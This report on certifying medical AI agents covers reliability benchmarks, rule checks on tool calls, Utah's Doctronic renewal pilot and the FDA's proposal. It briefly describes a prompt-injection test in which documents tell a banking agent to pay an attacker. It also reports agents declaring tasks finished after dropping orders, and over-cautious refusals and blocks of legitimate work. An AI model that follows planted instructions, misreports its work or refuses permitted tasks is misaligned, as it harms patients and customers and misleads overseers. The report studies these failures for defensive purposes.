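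Several experiments in 2026 measured both figures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 service tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim under a company's written policy. Each model tried each task 20 times with a simulated customer and a fresh copy of the database. A program then checked the database for wrong, missing or extra changes, so a model got no credit for a polite closing message if the refund had not gone through.

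*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 clinical tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. The agent had to read the patient's record, place orders and write a note, which took 27 tool calls on average. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks from healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment, and the agent had to follow a handbook of 1,290 documents.

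| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Service tasks | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Service tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Physicians' tasks | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Healthcare administration | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 28.0% | 18.7% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are nine points apart on average success, but 30 points apart on succeeding in every repeated run. Anyone choosing between them from single runs would badly underestimate the difference in consistency.

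The formula pᵏ doesn't fit these results if p is the overall average. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%), but it did so on 241 tasks. Its success rate on the other 266 averaged 36%, so it resembles the consistent agent on some tasks and the erratic one on others. A maker could restrict a product to the tasks its agent completed in every test run, but 20 runs are a small sample. An agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing it in all 20.

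A newer model isn't always better. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 24% of the 333 clinical tasks in *KlinikeBench* (2026), compared with 17% for GPT-5.5. But on Li and colleagues' service tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%.

### Different orders for the same patient

A pass/fail score gives only a coarse summary of what an agent did. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the agents' orders directly. They used 50 MedAgentBench tasks in which the agent may have to write to the record. They ran each task five times with identical inputs for each combination of two small open models and two temperature settings, for a total of 1,000 runs.

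At temperature 0.7, an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others, and on 28 the runs that placed orders differed in a code, a dose or a recorded value. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing grade, so the grades did not show that the agent had failed in different ways. At temperature 0.05, its orders differed on 11 of 21 tasks.

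These models are far weaker than the best ones, and the team had compressed them to fit on one graphics card. No agent passed a task every time while varying what it ordered. The experiment therefore shows only that weak agents fail inconsistently. Researchers still need to test whether strong agents would give the same patient different but acceptable prescriptions on different runs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also found a fault in MedAgentBench. The test checks that an order is readable and reports success to the agent without carrying the order out. In some runs the agent had sent its order to the wrong address, so the team tried both the right and wrong addresses on the real record server. The server created the order at the right address and rejected it at the wrong one. In a hospital, the agent would have received an error message and might have corrected itself. Certification tests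 need an environment that returns the errors the real system would.

### Rule checks on tool calls

A rule check applies fixed rules to a proposed tool call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It uses no language model and changes nothing itself.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tried four such checks on τ²-bench, in which simulated airline customers ask an agent to change their bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because errors can build up over a long conversation. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. An agent that misapplies the policy therefore gets no error message, and 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were of this kind.

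With the checks in place, the smaller model's average success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed on all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team didn't repeat that test. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from the check on cancellations. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one, because the check uses the booking rather than what the customer says.

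Writing such rules by hand is slow. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract them from the written policy instead, but many were unusable. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that authenticate the user, so no conversation could start. Ordinary software then tested each candidate rule against the tool descriptions, which left 10 of the airline's 79 candidates. With those ten rules, the agent's forbidden changes fell from 234 of its 353 changes to 3 of 116, while permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113.

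*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about drug safety and had to register before it queried FDA data. Without a check to enforce this rule, the agent skipped registration 40 times in 15 trials. With the check, every unregistered query failed, and the agent registered and tried again.

### A renewal rule tested on every input

Suppose a company lets an agent call a program that renews prescriptions. Its rule check allows a renewal only if:

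- the drug is on a list of 200 approved drugs;
- the patient last saw a clinician no more than 365 days ago;
- the record shows no interaction flag, which warns that the patient's drugs may not be safe together.

The agent supplies the patient's number and the drug code. The check reads the date and the flag from the record, so the agent can't obtain a renewal by claiming that the patient came in last month.

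All of these inputs are structured, so the company can count their possible values. Suppose there are 5,000 drug codes, 10,000 values for the days since the last visit (0 to 9,998, or missing) and three for the flag (yes, no or missing). That makes 150 million combinations, and a program that tests a million a second would finish in two and a half minutes.

The check should allow exactly 200 × 366 × 1 = 73,200 combinations, counting day 0, and refuse the rest. If a programmer had treated a missing flag as "no flag", the check would allow 146,400, and the test program could print every combination wrongly allowed.

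This is a proof because it covers every combination. It stays valid when the company changes its language model, since it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. But the company has to make sure every renewal goes through the check. If the agent can also message the pharmacy, it may be able to request the drug that way.

### Sequences of allowed calls

Suppose the agent renews a 90-day supply on Monday, receives no confirmation because of a network fault, and tries again on Tuesday and Wednesday. The check allows all three calls because each one meets the rule when tested separately, and the patient ends up with 270 days of tablets.

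The company can add a condition that the patient has at most 30 days' supply left. It can then prove that no patient ever has more than 120 days' supply on record, whatever the agent does:

1. At the start, the patient has no more than 120 days' supply.
2. Each day that passes lowers the supply.
3. A renewal adds 90 days, but the check allows it only at 30 or below, so the result is at most 120.
4. No other tool changes the supply.

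Since no single step can break the limit, no sequence of steps can, whatever its length. This is a proof by induction, and it spares the tester from checking each sequence separately. The proof assumes that the record updates before the next call. If the update takes a day, a renewal requested in the meantime can still get through even if it exceeds the limit.

Researchers have begun to automate such proofs. In *Tether* (2026), a language model writes a proof that a policy keeps its guarantees over trajectories of any length, and the proof checker Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. *Soteria* (2026) verifies the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, checking that each call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no way of running it breaks the policy. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats verification before a run and blocking during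 it as separate groups of methods, and a medical product could use both.

All of these methods depend on somebody having anticipated the harmful sequence. Yu and colleagues also tested their checks on a banking agent that read documents containing an attacker's instructions to pay the attacker. The checks blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent sent the money to somebody the customer had paid before. The policy permitted these payments, though the customer had never asked for them.

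### False records and missing actions

The proof about renewals assumes that the record is correct. If a patient takes an over-the-counter painkiller that nobody wrote down, the record has no flag and the check allows the renewal, much as UpDoc's calculator correctly calculates a dose from a misheard reading. The agent can also supply the wrong patient's number, in which case the check reads the wrong record and may find no flag there.

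A rule check also runs only when the agent calls a tool, so an agent that never calls one complies with every rule, even if its patients run out of medication. Such omissions are common. Liu and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the main failure in carrying out actions was writing the right action in the note but never placing the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded 72 runs in which Llama 3.1 8B dropped an order that it placed on other attempts, and in 61 of them it declared the task finished. On *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 91% of tasks but scored 44% on clinical actions.

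A separate program with a timer can limit the damage. It could require every request to end in a renewal, a refusal or a handoff to a person within one working day, and alert staff when one doesn't. This ensures no request disappears, but the program can't determine whether a refusal was justified.

### What rule checks cost

The checks take microseconds. Their main drawback is that they block some legitimate actions. Reddy and colleagues measured this by comparing each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times. A check on baggage charges blocked 42 calls, and 40 of those were legitimate. A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so a check like that can do more harm than an agent that is only sometimes wrong.

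A blocked agent may also fail to find another way to proceed. In one airline task, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed on all five runs.

In the banking test, Yu and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. Without attacks, the agent's task success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. One legitimate task was to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rule allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or paid before, so it blocked the payment. The same rule blocks payment of forged bills, which it cannot distinguish from real ones.

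For the renewal agent, the equivalent is a patient who last saw a clinician 370 days ago and can't get a blood pressure drug. The company should hand such requests to a pharmacist and count them. It also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go through, which is reasonable in an experiment. For prescriptions, refusing the call is safer, though it delays more renewals.

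The company can find some bad rules before release by testing them on recorded runs in which the agent worked without checks. A rule that would have blocked many tool calls in successful runs is probably wrong. Yu and colleagues caught a rule this way that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls in successful runs.

### Trajectories as certification evidence

Mirto and colleagues argue that trust in an agent should rest on evidence about its trajectories under realistic conditions, and that the maker should update this evidence after release. Qi and colleagues would base release decisions on the agent's process as well as the outcome, for example on how often it breaks a constraint. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence to expect at each of six phases, from specification to monitoring.

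For the renewal agent, such a file would contain the trajectories from repeated test runs, with every call, result and software version. It would also record each time a clinician reversed the agent's action or let through a call that the check had blocked, and why. A low number of overrides can mean that the agent is good or that the staff have stopped checking its work, so the company would need to know how many cases the staff reviewed.

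The file would also define what triggers retesting, such as a new model, a new tool, or an unusually high number of blocked calls. If the check normally blocks 2% of calls, then 1,000 calls in a week should produce about 20 blocks, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 33. If there were 40 in a week, the company would have to find out what had changed and repeat its tests.

Engineers often organize evidence like this in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the claim that the agent handles renewals safely, it might look like this:

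| What has to be true | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The check refuses every call that breaks the rule | Test of all 150 million combinations | Proof |
| Every renewal goes through the check | Review of the agent's access rights | Inspection |
| Dates and flags in the record are correct | Comparison of sampled records with what patients report | Measured error rate |
| The agent acts on every valid request | Repeated runs and the timer's alerts | Measured failure rate |
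| The rule is medically sound | Clinicians' review and override records | Judgment |

An assessor can see at once that the proof covers one of the five rows, but someone told only that the renewal agent was "formally verified" might assume it covered all five.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) logs every tool call so that others can replay it, and grades both the agent's answer and how it investigated the patient's record. Scale Labs reports that the best of 16 agent systems reached 76.1% accuracy. Counting correct answers only when the investigation behind them was sound lowered the systems' accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 points and changed their ranking, so grading final answers alone misses flaws in how agents reach them.

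The complete package is mostly untested. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework empirically. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, tested a scheme with tool-call logs and automatic shutdown triggers on simulated hospitals and reported 56% to 63% fewer incidents than with no governance. But they assumed the incident rate and each scheme's detection rate, which largely determine the result. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most relied on benchmarks, simulations, old records or small expert reviews. Only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues surveyed dealt mainly with how evidence becomes outdated, which a company would need to know to set its retesting triggers well.

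Companies could start keeping these records now, since logging and rule checks are ordinary software and the FDA has proposed a test element for agents. None of these studies examined whether the records help an assessor make better decisions. Researchers could test this by planting faults in several agents, giving some assessors the full file and others only the usual test report, and counting how many faults each group finds.

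## Utah: an AI system that renews prescriptions

In Utah, a generative agent from Doctronic interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The state suspended some of its licensing rules so that Doctronic could test the agent on real patients. The plan is for physicians to check every renewal at first and only a small sample later. Seven months into the trial, physicians were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

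The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, this is the final contract. The parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, for a term of 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the system went live in December, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed it among the state's pilots on October 9. The original term ended two weeks later, and it is unclear whether the state granted an extension.

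### From request to renewal

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and checks that the name matches the patient's.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
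4. The agent asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. The agent approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician. Each renewal costs $4, and patients the agent turns down get a free video consultation, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

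The agent may not start a new drug or change a treatment. Its list of 192 drugs includes vitamin E, antidepressants and blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. A fixed rule check on each renewal call could enforce these limits.

The medical judgment is harder to secure because a dispensing record contains no lab results or doctor's notes. If a doctor told a patient last week to stop taking a drug, Surescripts may still show an active prescription, and the agent would have to learn of the change from the patient.

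In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to health records. That would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask for the records, or offer a free telehealth visit, and let patients refuse both. It argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the presence of metformin and several statins on the list, because the memo's own examples of useful records include kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins.

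The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed requiring questions about bleeding before every refill, current lab results on file and a physician visit at around day 90. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, later listed one drug as removed and clearer procedures for certain others.

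### How physician review shrinks

The agreement counts patients across the whole drug list, with no separate quota for each class of drug.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | 95% upper bound if they find no dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24%, for all 1,250 patients |
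| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

The bounds come from the rule of three and treat each patient as one observation. A first phase with no dangerous errors would still be compatible with such an error for one patient in 83, or 1.2%. Counting only approvals is fairer, because refusals can't send anyone the wrong drug. The agent approved 72% of requests in the early results. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce 180 approvals, and the bound would rise to 1.7%.

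The bound is much weaker for any particular kind of drug. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners. If seven of the first 250 patients took one of them, finding no errors in those seven cases would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. The state could require a minimum number of reviewed cases for each class of drug, so that the agent isn't given more freedom with blood thinners because of good results with hay fever tablets.

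In Phase Two, a patient may already have taken the tablets when a physician finds the mistake. In Phase Three, physicians would never see most mistakes through routine review. If one renewal in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians reviewing a 10% sample would catch about one unsafe renewal for every 10,000 issued. By then, ten patients would have received an unsafe renewal.

It is also unclear what Doctronic must show before each step. The agreement lists measures for Phase One, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, but it gives no number either. An FDA change control plan, by contrast, must set pass marks in advance.

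The size of the second review is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase Two as a check of 10% of cases. If that meant 100 of the next 1,000 patients, finding no errors would give an upper bound of only 3% on the error rate for that phase. Checking 10% of cases would also be a change to the protocol, which would need the state's written approval.

### The first results

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many requests the agent approved and refused and how often physicians agreed, with a random sample of redacted conversations. It must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital and never tell the company.

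About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

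In May the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages without case counts, so the last column below shows the equivalent counts for a hypothetical 250 requests.

| Result | Reported share | Cases, if there were 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
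| Agent referred the case without recommending renewal | 28% | 70 |
| Physician thought the referral was appropriate | 69% of those | 48 |
| Physician thought it was overly cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

The state published these figures, but the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, and a second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had disputed. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 164 and objected to 9% of them, as the first physicians did overall, both physicians would have approved only about 149 of the 180 renewals, or 83%.

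Some disagreement between physicians and the agent is normal. The state claims in its slides that physicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. A good test of this claim would have two physicians judge the same randomly chosen cases without seeing each other's answers or the agent's.

The physicians also based their judgment on the information the agent had gathered, so if the agent failed to ask about a new painkiller, the physician could approve the same unsafe renewal as the agent. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. Testers could check for missing information by having a clinician interview some of the same patients and comparing the two histories.

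In its proposal to the state, Doctronic relied on a different study, by a team that included the company's two founders. In 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study found no clinical hallucinations, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to 0.6%. Urgent-care visits are mostly for new complaints, so these figures are of little help in judging whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

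### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of its 14 members wrote in a letter of April 20 that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without a clinician can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

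The state refused the next day, because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defense of Phase One, but not of the later phases, when patients could receive drugs before or without a physician's review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly criticizes pilots in which human review becomes occasional.

The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. In its May memo, it describes clinicians covering for colleagues who approve queues of requests after only a limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. But the state concedes in the memo that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information the agent lacks, such as what they learn by talking to the patient face to face, and that a patient's history matters most in chronic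 disease, which the trial covers.

The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). People outside the government will help evaluate the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

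An outside team tried to manipulate the system and reported potential vulnerabilities. The state replied that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that "hard stops" prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. In its proposal, written before the launch, Doctronic also promised that a language model would review every conversation for safety.

The hard stops are reassuring if fixed code enforces them. They protect patients less when a drug is on the approved list, because an ordinary patient who wants to avoid a doctor's visit also has a reason to hide a side effect.

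### What Utah waived, and who is liable

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements", which temporarily relax state rules for one company. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the prescription renewal system, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office had earlier made agreements with a mental health app for teenagers and a dental diagnosis company, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

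The division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the agent renews a prescription under the agreement. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A physician may still be listed as the prescriber, and the division agreed not to discipline physicians for letting their names be used on renewals without having direct contact with the patient.

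Federal law still applies, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. That signal doesn't settle whether the system is legally a medical device. Software that decides whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug appears to fit the definition, since its purpose is to treat disease.

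Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's law, describes the approach as "doctor, not device". HIT Consultant (2026) takes this to mean that automation should support human judgment rather than replace it. Phase One fits that reading, but in Phase Three the agent would make most decisions alone.

The waivers don't stop an injured patient from suing. Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and has to cover claims against the two state offices that arise from its work. The named physician is protected from the division's discipline but not from lawsuits. The agreement leaves open whether a court should treat a bad renewal as malpractice, which depends on what a careful physician would have done, or as the result of a defective product.

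Doctronic tried to limit such claims in its terms of service. It asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap. In its May memo, the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment. The later slides list updated terms that clarify liability.

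### A license for an agent

Utah's slides list physician licensing as one of several possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise the system as it does doctors. The Doctronic trial already resembles a residency, in which a new doctor gets less supervision with experience. The FDA has proposed its own comparison with clinicians for testing generative devices.

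Certification works best when an assessor can state in advance what a product should do. A license suits work too varied to specify this way. It limits the kinds of decisions the holder may make, requires supervision and allows the state to withdraw permission. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time for any reason, which is much easier than revoking a doctor's license.

But a residency is useful because the doctor who finishes it is the same person who was supervised, whereas a company can replace its model overnight. A fault in the agent could also affect every patient who uses it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. The threat of losing a license gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but with software, that threat can influence only the company.

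The state could use both approaches, certifying the parts that follow fixed rules, such as the drug list and the ban on new prescriptions, and supervising the agent's judgment about individual patients. The license would then have to specify which version of the agent it covers.

### If the model changes during the trial

The agreement has no clause on replacing the underlying model. Doctronic must follow its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval. But the proposal doesn't name a model, so the company could argue that a replacement isn't an amendment. Doctronic also promises "continuous system optimization" in the proposal, including the use of clinical outcomes in training. The required software integrity checks might detect tampering, but they wouldn't stop an update Doctronic intended.

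Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some referrals too cautious. This would help patients who were refused a safe renewal, but it could also lead the agent to approve unsafe ones. If Doctronic made the change after 200 patients, only the last 50 in Phase One would test the new version. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 50, the upper bound on the new version's error rate would be 6%, although the company had completed its 250 reviews.

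Utah could fix this without a new law, because the agreement lets the office impose additional safeguards. The office could require Doctronic to report every change to the model, its prompt or its approval threshold, and to test the new version on saved cases. Saved cases can't show whether a new model asks patients the right questions, so the state could also restart the count of 250 after a change of model and have physicians approve every renewal again.

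## The FDA proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

Utah may one day license AI systems much as it licenses doctors. The FDA is considering a related idea for medical devices that use generative AI. Manufacturers would give a device an exam like those clinicians take, try it in more realistic clinical settings, and keep checking it after release.

The FDA published this idea on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it doesn't address whether current law would allow the approach it describes.

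The FDA is looking beyond its usual methods because, as Eglovitch reports, a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for makers to test a representative sample.

### Two committee meetings

The paper came after two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee met for the first time on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative devices in general. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, the members debated whether responsibility for these products should fall to the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use them. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

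Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. In November 2025 the committee met again to discuss digital mental health devices.

### Two scales of risk

The FDA would rate each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels: information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

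| The paper's example | What the software does | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives advice | Limited |
| Whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain | Gives advice | Severe |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Prescribes by itself | Lower than for stroke |
| Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Starts the orders by itself | Severe |

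A device's position depends on what it does in practice, so an instruction is still an instruction if the device adds "talk to your doctor." The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, since a chatbot might begin by explaining that chest pain has many causes and end by telling the patient that theirs can wait until Monday.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that too little advice to seek care may delay treatment, while too much may cause anxiety and unnecessary care. The FDA is also considering whether to treat errors as more serious when the user is a patient, who may be unable to spot them.

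A device's autonomy can change without anyone editing its software. Doctronic's agent, for example, acts under supervision in the first phase of Utah's trial and would act almost autonomously in the third.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. Less supervision makes harm more probable, since fewer people can stop an error. But the probability also depends on how often the device is wrong, and neither scale measures that. Suppose a supervised agent is wrong in one case out of 100 and the doctor catches nine errors out of ten. One patient in 1,000 is exposed to an error. An unsupervised agent that is wrong in one case out of 2,000 exposes half as many patients, although it ranks higher for independence.

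The scales are therefore more useful for deciding how much evidence a maker needs than for ranking finished products. The FDA suggests using them to set evidence requirements but hasn't yet explained how. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper doesn't match regions of the grid to amounts of testing or to the three legal classes of device.

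### Ten benchmark elements

The examination would consist of benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test questions and cases. The maker would run them on the finished product, with its prompts, filters and tools, rather than on the foundation model alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements in four groups. The FDA would choose among the elements according to the device's purpose and risk.

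| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case gets worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper questions |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
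| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions and no hasty diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Language the patient understands, without pressure |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Different groups of patients | Accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
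| Agentic | Planning and acting | Safe plans, tool errors and human checkpoints |

This list is much broader than the four criteria Woebot's reviewers used. Tessa's reply to "Don't eat" could have met those criteria but should fail the test for recognizing emergencies.

The agentic element has three parts. The agent has to plan within safe limits, as when the prescription renewal agent checks for interactions before it sends a renewal. It has to detect when a tool fails. If a renewal gets no confirmation, a competent agent checks the record before trying again, so that the patient doesn't receive two supplies. And it has to wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

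A benchmark can only estimate how often the agent stops for approval. The company could instead build the checkpoint into a separate program that rejects any irreversible call without a signed approval. Testers could then prove that the rule holds for every call that passes through that program. It would make sense for the FDA to ask for a proof wherever a fixed rule is enough, and to use benchmarks for other questions, such as whether the agent's plan is medically sensible.

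The maker would have to choose its methods and pass marks beforehand. Those judging the answers, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that outside organizations might run the tests and look after the data. Innolitics hopes for a common examination, which would let reviewers compare scores across products.

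Lenz objects that a pass mark should follow from a specification of what the designers set out to build, and that the paper never explains how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. The makers of the chest-pain checker had the same difficulty under IEC 62304 when they had to decide which words count as reporting chest pain. Somebody still has to write the missing definitions, though a standard examination could supply some of them.

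### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It suggests five forms, in order of increasing rigor:

1. Run the device on inputs saved from real patients.
2. Run it in a live clinic but keep its output out of patient care, an arrangement called shadow deployment.
3. Have it talk to actors trained to play patients.
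4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, perhaps a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The first two forms suit software that reads a record and makes a decision. They work less well for conversations because, as in Limbic's recordings, the patient is answering questions that the device being tested didn't ask.

Actors can answer whatever the agent asks, so they can test a whole conversation. But they are expensive, and a trained actor may describe an illness more clearly than a frightened patient. If ten actors each played 30 cases and none of the 300 conversations went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

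Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard seems modest and fair, since patients already see doctors who are worse than the median, but the comparison needs to account for which cases the device gets wrong as well as how many. If the median doctor misses three subtle cases out of 100, a device that misses two subtle cases and one obvious heart attack would have the same score.

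### The academic case for an examination

Innolitics names three academic works that the FDA cites: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. According to the FDA, two recent studies conclude that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The studies propose a system modeled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

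The case for this proposal is that medicine has long had to authorize people whose future decisions nobody can list. An examiner asks a new doctor a few hundred questions and infers from the answers that the doctor will cope with cases the exam didn't cover. If that inference also worked for a generative agent, it would fill a gap left by IEC 62304 and change control plans, whose tests cover only behavior somebody has specified.

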